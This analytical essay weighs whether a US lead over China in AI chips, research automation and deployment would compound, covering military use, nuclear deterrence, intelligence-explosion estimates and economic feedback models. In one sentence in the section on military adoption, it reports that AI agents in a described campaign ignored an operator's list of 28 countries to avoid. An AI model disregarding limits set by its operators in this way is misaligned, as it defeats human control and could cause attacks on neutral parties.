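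Amodei's argument about industry is stronger, because China's larger manufacturing sector would matter in a war that destroyed thousands of drones and missiles. The United States would need to increase its own production as well as its AI workforce.

### Weeks or years

According to Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter, Anthropic's claim that governments can field new military AI "in weeks, not years" relies on a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where the cycle of developing and testing weapons has shrunk to weeks. Against the claim, Ding cites the slow spread of earlier technologies and evidence of hype about AI in drones. He also describes an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers had AI write all of a product's code and, for a time, spent every Friday cleaning up poor output. An army would have to make far more adjustments of this kind.

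How soon a military can use better AI depends on what else has to change. Cyber units can use a new model almost as soon as they get it, and the reports about the National Security Agency came about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. An army can update the software of drones it already owns within weeks. But if the new software needs a better sensor, the army may have to replace the drones, and a factory making 10,000 a month would take two years to replace a fleet of 240,000. The missile submarines in OpenAI's example take even longer, since the military plans them decades ahead.

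Commanders also have to trust the agents. In the campaign that Ezra and Zhang describe, the operator gave the agents a list of 28 countries to avoid, and they ignored it. A military with agents like these could accidentally attack a neutral country. Testing for such failures takes time, but a government that is losing a war may skip it.

### From an advantage to domination

Bauschard asks how a marginal advantage in AI models would become military domination. He wants to know whether the advantage works reliably outside tests, can defeat the other side's countermeasures and will last beyond the next model release. A Chinese system would meet his standard if it could attack American weapons and infrastructure and the United States could neither detect the attacks nor recover from them.

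Situational Awareness makes the most ambitious claim about AI's military value. Aschenbrenner compares superintelligence with the technology of the 1991 Gulf War, when a coalition perhaps 20 to 30 years ahead defeated Iraq's army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people, and Iraq lost tens of thousands. He expects AI to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten years of progress per year, a two- to three-year lead in AI would match the coalition's. The current lead of three to eight months would be worth only about two and a half to seven years of progress, and factories would still have to produce the weapons.

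Nuclear weapons make domination much harder. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* recalls the strategist Bernard Brodie's conclusion in 1946 that the chief purpose of armed forces had changed from winning wars to averting them. A country that can still destroy several cities after losing every other battle is very dangerous to attack. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could overcome even nuclear deterrence by locating submarines and mobile missile launchers, sabotaging them with tiny drones and shooting down the remaining missiles.

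Destroying all of a country's hidden launchers would require almost perfect reliability. If the country has 50 launchers and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, there is a 39.5% chance that at least one survives. Even at 99.9% per launcher, that chance is about 5%. The attacker also can't rehearse the whole operation against the real enemy.

IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence. It also argues that China would probably have time to notice and react to a surge in AI progress over months or years, for example by building more launchers or putting them on higher alert. An unexpected breakthrough could leave less time. Higher alert would protect the launchers but raise the risk of an accidental war.

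Nuclear deterrence does much less to prevent smaller conflicts. No government is likely to fire nuclear missiles over a stolen database or a few sunken patrol boats. AI workers could therefore give one country a real advantage in espionage, cyber attacks and limited wars, even if each country could still destroy the other.

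## Estimating what AI copies add to AI research

Agents that do AI research can improve every other agent or reduce the compute it needs, unlike agents that do work such as processing insurance claims. If research agents find a way to run a model with 10% less compute, a country whose chips could run 45 million agents can run 50 million, and one whose chips could run 5 million can run about 5.6 million. The discovery takes the same amount of research however many agents use it, so the country with more chips gains more from it. If the improved agents then do better research, the result is recursive self-improvement.

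### Why nine times the compute gives three times the speed

Parrack's estimate of 1.9 times the research speed from 3.5 times the compute implies an exponent of about 0.5:

research speed ratio = (compute ratio)^0.5

Nine times the compute then gives only three times the speed, and doubling the speed takes four times the compute.

One reason is that researchers who work in parallel often duplicate one another's work. Another is that experiments depend on earlier results. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, point out that a longer run allows more rounds of learning, while a bigger cluster only allows more experiments in each round. If a project needs 20 experiments that each take a day, and each builds on the one before, it takes 20 days on any number of chips. With nine times the chips, the team could try nine versions each day and continue from the best one, which helps but does not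 make the project nine times as fast.

Parrack offers the 1.9 only as a rough figure, and the result is sensitive to the exponent:

| Exponent | Speed with 3.5 times the compute | Speed with 9 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 times | 1.9 times |
| 0.5 | 1.9 times | 3 times |
| 0.7 | 2.4 times | 4.7 times |

### When progress speeds itself up

Some researchers expect a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating without any more chips or human researchers. Whether this can happen depends on how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Economists call this number the returns to research, or r. Progress accelerates if r is above 1.

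The threshold is 1 because ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of the total takes twice as much work as the one before. If efficiency more than doubles during one doubling, the same chips can then run more than twice as many AI researchers, so they finish the next one sooner.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the first doubling takes 12 months, and we ignore duplicated work. Each doubling then takes 2 ÷ 2^r times as long as the last:

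| Returns to research (r) | Second doubling | Fifth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 13.5 months | 19 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.07 | 11.4 months | 9.9 months |
| 1.89 | 6.5 months | 1 month |
| 4 | 1.5 months | 2 hours |

No lab could run the necessary experiments in two hours, so some other limit would stop the process long before that. At 1.07, progress accelerates so slowly that people might not notice for years.

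Published estimates cover this whole range. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares several of them, including a 2025 Forethought report in which Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson put r between 1 and 4. Eth and Davidson compared how fast software had improved in several fields with how fast research inputs had grown. Other studies in the comparison give central estimates of 0.83 for computer chess, about 1.2 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. Only the language-model study has a range entirely above 1.

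Tadepalli's own estimate of r is 1.07. The compute needed to run a model of a given quality has fallen by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while the staff of leading labs has grown about 2.4-fold a year. These rates are so close that a small error in either could put r below 1.

Tadepalli also thinks this condition is not enough, because it treats many weak researchers as equal to one strong researcher. By that logic, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore adds a second condition, that the share of research tasks AI can do must also grow fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people slow down the rest. If AI can do a larger share of tasks but efficiency stays the same, the same chips provide no additional AI labor to cover them.

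Both conditions hold in 49% of Tadepalli's simulated cases. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, since the cases only reflect the spread of published estimates. Efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of cases, and measuring it better would do more to settle the question than measuring all the other inputs better.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, measure the feedback more directly. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on Epoch AI's index of general ability raised research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's models gained 16 points from February 2025 to Claude Opus 4.8, and its staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. That works out to 9% per point, and the staff probably overstated the gain. Cunningham and colleagues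 conclude that the feedback is still too weak to sustain acceleration but is getting stronger.

The 15% threshold assumes r is 1. With the language-model estimate of 1.89, the threshold would fall to about 8%, so 9% would be just enough. The value of r therefore remains in dispute under both approaches.

### Can researchers replace experiments?

AI research needs chips for experiments as well as for running AI researchers, but Tadepalli's model leaves out the experiments. If every new idea needs a large experiment, a lab that adds AI researchers without adding chips for experiments will soon have more ideas than it can test.

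Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, looked for evidence in how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek spent money between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing became much cheaper compared with researchers' wages. If labs respond to such a change by using much more compute per employee, the two inputs are probably easy to substitute. Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution in two ways:

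| What they count as the input | Elasticity | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 2.58 | Researchers can replace compute |
| Number of experiments near the size of the lab's largest models | −0.10, not distinguishable from zero | Researchers cannot replace experiments |

The results differ because the largest models grew so quickly. A unit of compute became cheaper, but the price of an experiment near the size of the largest model rose faster than wages. Labs still spent a growing share of their money on compute. In the first version, they appear to have replaced people with cheap compute, while in the second they appear to have paid more for experiments they could not do without.

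Which version is right depends on whether small experiments predict what will work in large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study in which training efficiency improved 1.5 times a year for small models and 2.5 times a year for the largest ones. If some improvements matter only at large scale, labs need large experiments to find them, which would support the second version. But AI researchers might learn to draw better conclusions from small tests.

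The data are too limited to decide between the two versions. They contain only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every lab always used a third as much compute for research as for training. When they calculated the price of compute differently, the first estimate dropped from 2.58 to 0.89. An estimate below 1 means that experiments would eventually limit progress in that version too.

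The two versions have almost opposite implications for export controls. Suppose a Chinese lab has as many researchers as an American one, counting both humans and AIs, but a ninth as much compute for experiments. If both inputs have equal weight, its research effort would be about 47% of the American lab's at an elasticity of 2.58, and only 11% at an elasticity of zero. A shortage of compute for experiments would make an intelligence explosion less likely but also make a lead in chips more valuable for research.

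### The evidence of 2026

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, describes how far one leading lab has automated its own work. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its products and tools in May. In the second quarter, a typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

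Anthropic also gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. The average speedup rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speedup. This task has a clear goal, whereas much of research consists of deciding what to try.

To test that kind of judgment, Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had chosen a poor next step and had its models suggest what to do instead. A second model rated Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But when the researcher's choice was already strong, the second model rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

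Human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, and this limits what more copies can add. Suppose agents do 80% of a lab's work ten times as fast as people, and people do the other 20% at the old speed. The lab then works 3.6 times as fast. Nine times as many agents would raise this to 4.8 times at most. If agents did everything, human speed would no longer limit the lab, and Anthropic expects that the supply of compute would then largely set the pace. The number of research copies a country can run may therefore matter much more once agents do all the work than it does now.

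METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small pilot experiment in November that compared two models without relying on users' reports of their own productivity. Participants had eight hours for a single task, speeding up a program for adjusting a model, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so the better model made them about 1.8 times as fast.

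Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal*, from October, tests how well models design experiments and interpret the results. A model plans experiments for eight open-ended research tasks, and a separate coding agent runs them on one H100 for up to 40 hours. *TasteVal* compares the models with the best attempt on each task by 24 recruited experts. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts (95% range: 1.15 to 4.37). The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

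At that pace, a model four months behind would need about 2.5 times as much computing time to match the leader's result. Good judgment would then partly substitute for chips, and an American lead in models would add to the lead in compute. But while recent models have rapidly become quicker at reaching a good result, the quality of the final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. By that measure, the leader's final result would be only about 1.2 times as good as that of the model four months behind.

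The tasks in *TasteVal* also have quick, clear feedback. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) instead asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. Experts can be wrong, but for many research plans there is no faster check than their judgment.

It is less clear whether this help has sped up AI progress as a whole. In August, IFP found good evidence that labs were automating more of their research, but limited evidence of faster progress. Anthropic's own tests showed a steeper trend since Mythos Preview, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speedup as of August. IFP also thinks full automation might only maintain the current rate of progress, because discoveries keep getting harder. Its report cites a simple METR forecast that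 AI will do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032.

### Fast and slow forecasts

Forecasters who know this evidence still disagree about the timing. Ege Erdil, who helped produce the computer chess estimate of 0.83, gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, puts the same chance above 50%. Both gave their forecasts in a debate hosted by Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

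Patel has moved toward the faster view. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, partly because it has advanced so quickly in fields where answers are easy to check. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) estimates that a software intelligence explosion, if it happens, has about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten.

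Even Erdil's 20% is high enough to include in an estimate of what research copies are worth. But if Erdil's median date is right, most of the chips a country buys in 2026 will have worn out or become obsolete before AI does all AI research.

### Whether the gains stay at home

An American discovery changes the ratio of AI workers only until China learns of it. If the United States had nine times as many chips as China and American research doubled the number of agents each chip can run, the United States would have an 18-to-one lead in agents. After Chinese companies copied the method, the lead would return to nine to one, although both countries would have twice as many agents as before.

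Research results can leave a lab in several ways:

- **Distillation** works on any model whose answers a rival can collect. A lab can prevent it by keeping the model to itself, but then earns nothing from selling access.
- **Theft of weights** provides the finished model at once. It does not explain how to build the next one.
- **Copied methods**, whether from publications or from espionage, let a rival improve its own models. They may be the most useful in the long run, because the rival can build on them.

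American companies can learn from Chinese publications in the same way.

Parrack says American labs are not on track to protect themselves against a foreign government and would probably need help. IFP wants federal agencies to help companies stop distillation and to test security guidelines for model weights in a government facility. Goldstein reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Such an order can make distillation harder, but it does not stop a rival from using methods it has already copied.

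When research speeds up, the same delay in copying gives the United States a larger lead. The compute needed to run a model of a given quality falls about threefold a year, by one of the estimates Tadepalli uses. If China copies each improvement after four months, each American chip can do about 1.4 times as much work as an equivalent Chinese chip, and a nine-to-one lead in chips becomes about 13 to one in agents. If American research went three times as fast and copying still took four months, each American chip could do three times as much work, and the lead in agents would be 27 to one. If copying took only two weeks, the lead would be just over 10 to one, even with the faster research.

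### If China pools its compute

Parrack considers the objection that China might combine its compute in one national project while American companies keep competing.

Suppose the United States has nine units of compute to China's one, five American companies have equal shares of 1.8 units each, and every project uses all its compute for research. With an exponent of 0.5, the leading American project would have these advantages:

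| Arrangement | Compute ratio between leading projects | Research speed ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Companies in both countries compete (Parrack's estimate) | 3.5 to 1 | 1.9 to 1 |
| China pools two thirds of its compute | 2.7 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 |
| China pools all its compute | 1.8 to 1 | 1.3 to 1 |
| Both countries pool all their compute | 9 to 1 | 3 to 1 |

Pooling would remove much, but not all, of the American lead in research. But if we count the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, the United States has only about 5.3 times as much compute as China. Each of the five companies would then have about as much compute as a fully pooled Chinese project.

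China would find it difficult to pool all its compute, because its Huawei chips, several generations of Nvidia chips and rented chips in other countries can't easily work together on one large training run, though they could still run separate experiments. Pooling also has diminishing returns, so merging three equal projects would make research only about 1.7 times as fast. And a single project may spend years on the wrong method, while five competing companies are more likely to try several.

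American companies also learn from one another, so the country can progress faster than any one lab. In an emergency, the US government could try to combine some of their compute or have them share results. That would take months, during which a Chinese project already running might make good progress.

Pooling compute for research would also leave China with fewer AI workers for everything else. If it used two thirds of its chips for research, it would have 0.33 units left. The United States would have 4.5 units left even if it used half of its compute for research, so its lead in deployed agents would grow from 9:1 to about 13.5:1.

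## Testing whether a deployment lead compounds

Faster AI research is only one way a lead could widen. A country with more AI agents at work may also earn more and can use the money to buy more chips, and its developers can learn from more use of their models. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) built an economic model for RAND to find out when these feedback loops would make a lead permanent.

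Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that reinforces itself so strongly that nothing the follower can feasibly do will restore the balance in time. The size of a lead doesn't determine whether it qualifies, because a large lead may fade and a small one may keep growing. The definition is purely economic and leaves open whether the richer country could also dominate the other militarily.

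### Three equations for three gaps

The model tracks three gaps between a leader and a follower. The technology gap, x, compares how productive each unit of labor is, whether human or AI. The deployment gap, z, compares how much AI adds to each country's human workforce. The hardware gap, h, compares the chips, data centers and energy available to run AI. The gaps change each year as follows:

change in x = φ + λx × x + β × (the smaller of z and h)

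change in z = ξ + ρ × x + λz × z − τ × (the amount by which z exceeds h, if any)

change in h = ψ + μ × y + λh × h

Here y is the gap in income per person. If investment adjusts quickly, y equals x + z when hardware is plentiful and x + h when it is scarce. The other symbols are fixed numbers:

| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations | "Stable gap" case |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 | 0.5 each |
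| λx | How fast the technology gap fades (if negative) or feeds its own growth (if positive) | −0.30 to 0.50 | −0.15 |
| λz | How fast the deployment gap fades | −0.36 to −0.09 | −0.15 |
| λh | How fast the hardware gap fades | −0.37 to −0.10 | −0.15 |
| β | How much deployment improves technology | 0 to 1 | 0.2 |
| ρ | How much better technology increases deployment | 0 to 1 | 0.4 |
| τ | How strongly scarce hardware holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.4 |
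| μ | How much extra income goes into hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 | 0.05 |

Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio, so doubling a gap squares the ratio. A three-to-one lead is a gap of about 1.1, and a nine-to-one lead is a gap of about 2.2.

A ninefold lead in AI workers can be a very small deployment gap in this model, because z also counts human workers. Suppose one country has 9 AI agents for every 100 human workers, the other has 1, and each agent does as much work as a person. Their effective workforces per person are then 1.09 and 1.01, a difference of 8%. With 90 and 10 agents per person instead, the ratio would be 8.3 to one.

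In the model, hardware counts as scarce when the leader's deployment gap is larger than its hardware gap. If the United States had a much larger lead in chips than in the use of AI, hardware would count as plentiful, even if Chinese companies were severely short of chips.

### Two loops that can widen a lead

If λx is positive, the technology gap adds to its own growth through recursive self-improvement. Sytsma shows that a lead can also grow when λx is negative and technology steadily leaks to the follower.

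With plentiful hardware, this happens through a deployment loop, in which better technology leads to more deployment and the experience improves the technology. Once the head start is over, the lead grows if:

βρ > λxλz

The left side is the strength of the loop, and the right side is how fast the two gaps fade. With scarce hardware, extra deployment has to wait for extra chips, and the leader has to pay for these out of its higher income. In this reinvestment loop, the lead grows if:

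βμ > λx(λh + μ)

With plentiful hardware, the lead in Sytsma's "stable gap" case would grow, because the first condition holds (0.08 exceeds 0.0225). A technology gap of 1 can sustain a deployment gap of 0.4 ÷ 0.15, or about 2.7. Learning from that deployment adds 0.53 a year to the technology gap, while only 0.15 a year fades.

When hardware is scarce, the same technology gap sustains a hardware gap of only 0.5. Learning then adds 0.10 a year, while 0.15 fades. The second condition fails because 0.010 is less than 0.015, so the lead does not grow.

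The conditions give the direction of change, and we can calculate its speed from the equations. With plentiful hardware, the gaps in this case would eventually double about every five years, turning a lead of three to one into nine to one. With scarce hardware, they would halve about every 32 years. A lead that fades this slowly may be as useful to a government as one that grows.

The case is also close to the boundary. If β and μ were each 20% higher, 0.0144 would exceed 0.0135 and the lead would grow even with scarce hardware, though it would take almost two centuries to double.

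### The simulations

Nobody knows the right values, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from the ranges in the table. The leader's head start lasted between 3 and 24 months, and each run covered 20 years. The results, averaged over all the runs, were:

- In 21% of runs, the two countries converged.
- In 28%, the lead grew but income per person did not become 100 times as high as the follower's. In these runs, the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years.
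- In 51%, the leader's income per person became at least 100 times as high as the follower's. If the two had started level, this would take a difference in growth of about 26 percentage points a year.

A longer head start made the 100-fold gap more common but hardly changed how often the countries converged, because the two conditions don't include the size of the initial lead. In the model, strong loops make a temporary lead permanent, and an extra year's head start can't substitute for them.

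Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 96% had a positive λx, meaning that AI improved itself. Among the others, reinvestment in hardware produced the gap in 80 runs (4% of the total), and deployment alone produced it in two. Deployment loops were rare partly because scarce hardware soon limited a growing deployment lead, after which further growth depended on reinvestment.

### How the ranges shape the results

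The simulations don't estimate how likely any of this is. They draw λx from a range of −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5% of draws are positive by construction. Sytsma set the upper limit by taking estimates of how much automated research would speed up software progress and assuming that a quarter of the speedup would remain as a gap between the countries. Assuming a twentieth instead would lower the limit to about 0.1. Research on AI's ability to speed up its own development, including the two conflicting estimates by Whitfill and Wu, doesn't settle whether λx is positive.

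We can estimate how the result would change with different odds of self-improvement. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive λx, and 1,942 of those reached the 100-fold gap. Only 82 of the other 1,500 or so did:

| Share of runs with self-improving AI | Share reaching a 100-fold gap |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 62.5%, as in the simulations | 51% |
| All | 78% |

Someone who considers self-improvement unlikely should therefore expect extreme outcomes to be rare, even if every other assumption is right.

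The values of β and ρ matter just as much for the remaining runs. Sytsma says they are "entirely without empirical precedent" and lets both vary from 0 to 1. βρ is 0.25 at the midpoint of both ranges. The other side of the first condition is only 0.034 at the midpoints for λz and the negative part of λx, so the deployment loop is much stronger. With scarce hardware, the midpoints give 0.026 against 0.028, which is almost exactly on the boundary. Narrower ranges for β could therefore change the results considerably.

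The model keeps all these numbers constant as the gap grows. Sytsma notes that imitation might become stronger when the leader is further ahead, because the follower has more to copy. The lead might then level off at a large size instead of growing without end. The model also leaves out trade in goods and services, so the follower can't benefit by buying them from the leader.

### If AI can't replace everyone

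Sytsma assumes that AI can do every job a person can do and is a perfect substitute for human labor. In an appendix, Sytsma relaxes this assumption by treating the two as imperfect substitutes. The deployment loops are then weaker while people still do much of the work, but they regain their strength as AI takes over. Sytsma concludes that imperfect substitution would affect when an advantage appears and how large it is, but would not rule one out.

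That reply works only if the elasticity of substitution is above 1. The appendix multiplies the effect of additional deployment by a factor that depends on this elasticity and on how much AI labor there already is. If a country has nine units of AI labor for each unit of human labor, the factor is 0.75 at an elasticity of 2 and rises toward 1 as AI labor grows. At an elasticity of 0.5, the factor is 0.1 and falls toward zero as AI labor grows.

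In the stable gap case with plentiful hardware, multiplying βρ by 0.75 gives 0.06, still well above 0.0225. Multiplying it by 0.1 gives 0.008, so the lead fades. Strong bottlenecks can therefore stop the deployment loop, and more AI workers would weaken it further. The calculation may understate learning, because a developer can learn from an agent's mistakes even when the agent's work adds little to national output.

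### The denial the model tests

Sytsma also tested whether the follower could still prevent a 100-fold gap by acting once the leader was five times as rich. Under "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced computing and tries to slow the leader's research and investment. Under "ecosystem containment", it tries to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, for example through technical standards and government purchasing rules.

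| Follower's policy | 100-fold gap prevented, self-improving AI | 100-fold gap prevented, other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Denial works well against the reinvestment loop because it weakens several links at once. If β in the stable gap case were 0.4 instead of 0.2, the lead would grow with scarce hardware, because 0.020 exceeds 0.015. Strong denial would reduce the first number to about 0.010 and raise the second to 0.030, so the lead would fade.

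The low success rate against self-improving AI depends heavily on the assumption that strong denial lowers λx by 0.06. A reduction of that size makes λx negative only if it started below 0.06. Values below 0.06 make up 12% of the positive range, close to the 11.5% of runs in which denial worked. A policy that slowed the leader's research more would succeed more often. Acting earlier also helps, and strong denial prevented about a quarter of these 100-fold gaps when the follower started early. The 92.8% figure comes from only about 80 runs.

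These results do not test US export controls, because the simulations model a follower trying to hold back the leader, and the United States is already ahead and wants to stay there. A closer match would be a policy that makes the hardware gap fade more slowly by keeping China from buying or making chips.

In the stable gap case with scarce hardware, if controls changed λh from −0.15 to −0.10, the right side of the second condition would drop to 0.0075, below the left side of 0.010. The lead would then grow, but it would take about 59 years to double. If the controls instead pushed China to build its own chip industry faster and λh became −0.20, the right side would rise to 0.0225 and the lead would fade sooner. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, predicts that US controls will "speed up" the development of Chinese chips, according to Ganglani.

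### AI revenue and new data centers

There is more evidence for the reinvestment loop than for the deployment loop. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes a "compute feedback loop" in which better AI brings in revenue, revenue pays for compute, and compute produces better AI. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August.

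80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* gives a theoretical case that a deployment lead compounds. Twice as much compute lets a company run twice as many copies of its AI and also train a better model. The extra copies alone might earn almost twice as much, and better copies would earn more. Epoch AI has made a similar argument for increasing returns, meaning that doubling all of a company's compute would more than double what its AI produces.

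Anthropic's finances show both how deployment can fund more compute and how much that compute costs. Most of the company's revenue comes from customers' use of tokens, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), so running more copies of its models brings in money fairly directly. Revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the same quarter, or close to 60 cents for every dollar of revenue.

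But Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company's operating expenses were $17.5 billion, slightly more than its revenue. Anthropic blamed the operating loss mainly on compute bought at short notice, which costs significantly more than compute under its long-term contracts. When many companies want chips at the same time, the price rises and each dollar of revenue buys fewer. Revenue growth also slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third.

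Outside investors have paid for much of the expansion. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and took in $13.07 billion in revenue, so it spent $2.60 for every dollar it earned. Investors' money speeds up the loop because companies can buy chips before customers have paid for them, but investors will keep providing it only while they expect enough revenue to follow.

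Anthropic's commitments depend on the same expectation. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts the company's purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, with $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030. Only about $70 billion is due within a year, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). After that, payments would average roughly $120 billion a year through 2030, about one and a half times Anthropic's current run-rate revenue.

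Growth at the leading developers also overstates growth in a country's AI workforce. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded faster than the world's supply of compute, which they can do only by taking a larger share of it. If Anthropic rents chips that another American company would have used, the American total stays the same. Once the leading developers have most of the available chips, their growth will depend on how quickly factories can make more.

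By Sytsma's measure, current investment is in the lower part of the simulated range. The range for μ corresponds to spending between 0.3% and 10% of national output on AI infrastructure. Epoch AI puts AI capital spending at almost $1 trillion a year, which is about 1% of world output, or about 3% of American output if we count all of it as American. In the stable gap case with scarce hardware, the lead would start to grow only once spending reached about 6% of national output. A higher β would lower that threshold.

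### Reinvestment in China

A loop in the United States widens the gap only if it is stronger than the one in China. Chinese companies are also spending heavily. In the third quarter of 2026, Tencent's capital spending rose 527% from a year earlier to $12.2 billion, and Alibaba's rose 60% to $7.5 billion, according to Ganglani. At that rate, the two companies would spend almost $80 billion a year, around 8% of the worldwide total.

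That rate may be unusual, because Tencent made large advance payments during the summer. But Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* reports that Tencent expects spending to stay near its peak through 2027.

Alibaba's AI revenue is growing quickly but doesn't yet cover its investment. *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026) reports that Alibaba earned 17.9 billion yuan (about $2.7 billion) from AI products in the quarter, the thirteenth in a row in which this revenue at least doubled from a year earlier. Anthropic earned more than six times as much. Alibaba's free cash flow was negative 34.5 billion yuan, and in August it sold new shares worth 80 billion Hong Kong dollars to pay for AI. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, says investment in AI computing can pay for itself within three years.

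Chips seem to limit the Chinese loop more than money does. Wu said Alibaba might lower its long-term targets for computing capacity because countries' rules on computing were changing. The model can't represent this well because it uses the same μ for both countries, so income turns into hardware equally easily in each. If export controls stop Chinese companies from turning revenue into chips, the hardware gap could grow even between equally rich countries.

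Controls may affect Chinese training more than deployment. Ganglani reports that Tencent's chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, told analysts the company could run its models on a "surprisingly limited number" of domestic chips. If that is true of other companies, Chinese agents can keep earning money and providing experience while the next models take longer to train. But Mitchell had a reason to reassure investors, and he was talking about a cloud business that mostly runs finished models.

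### Learning from use

The deployment loop needs both ρ and β. Better models have brought sudden increases in use, which is some evidence for ρ. Anthropic's annualized revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, and You and Bye suggest that coding agents had reached a critical level of ability around the end of 2025. The launch of ChatGPT had a similar effect on OpenAI.

Evidence for β is much weaker. If developers learned a great deal from people using their models, the company with the most users should have pulled ahead. But Anthropic, whose revenue was only $1 billion a year at the start of 2025, overtook OpenAI, which was then much larger. By the end of July 2026, Anthropic's annualized revenue had reportedly reached $65 billion, while OpenAI's was a little over $40 billion in August.

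This comparison doesn't rule out that a deployment lead compounds within one field. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, says the company's coding agent has 54% of the business coding market. Anthropic may have learned more from programmers than OpenAI learned from a much wider mix of users. Companies in one country can also hire each other's staff, so a company's lead over its rivals may fade faster than a country's.

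The country that runs the most agents doesn't always get the most useful experience, either. When an American company runs an open-weight Chinese model on its own servers, the Chinese developer normally gets no record of what the model did. And a developer probably learns less from the millionth insurance claim than from each of the first thousand, so nine times as much use may produce far less than nine times as much learning.

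### Imitation as a brake

Recent technology gaps in AI have faded faster than in any of the model's simulations. The lowest simulated value of λx is −0.30, at which a gap halves in about 2.3 years if nothing else affects it. PitchBook says a lead in benchmark scores halves in 6 to 12 months. That is an analyst's rule of thumb, but the three-to-eight-month lag of Chinese models also suggests fast imitation.

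A half-life of 12 months corresponds to a λx of about −0.7. With that value, the lead in the stable gap case would fade even with plentiful hardware, because 0.08 is less than 0.104. However, x includes how well companies organize their work as well as model scores, and organizational skills may take much longer to copy. If American companies prevented distillation and theft, λx would also move closer to zero.

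In a later RAND report, *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, Sytsma (2026) explains why imitation is hard to stop for good. The cost of reproducing a known ability keeps falling, so more groups can afford it even if the rules never change. Export controls delay imitation by raising that cost, and Sytsma thinks governments should use the extra time to prepare defenses.

Competition can also reduce the revenue a leader can reinvest. New prices and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan. But a company may keep its customers for some time after losing its technical lead, because changing suppliers is expensive. PitchBook points out that businesses have built Anthropic's coding agent into their software and compliance systems, so a slightly better rival model would not easily displace it.

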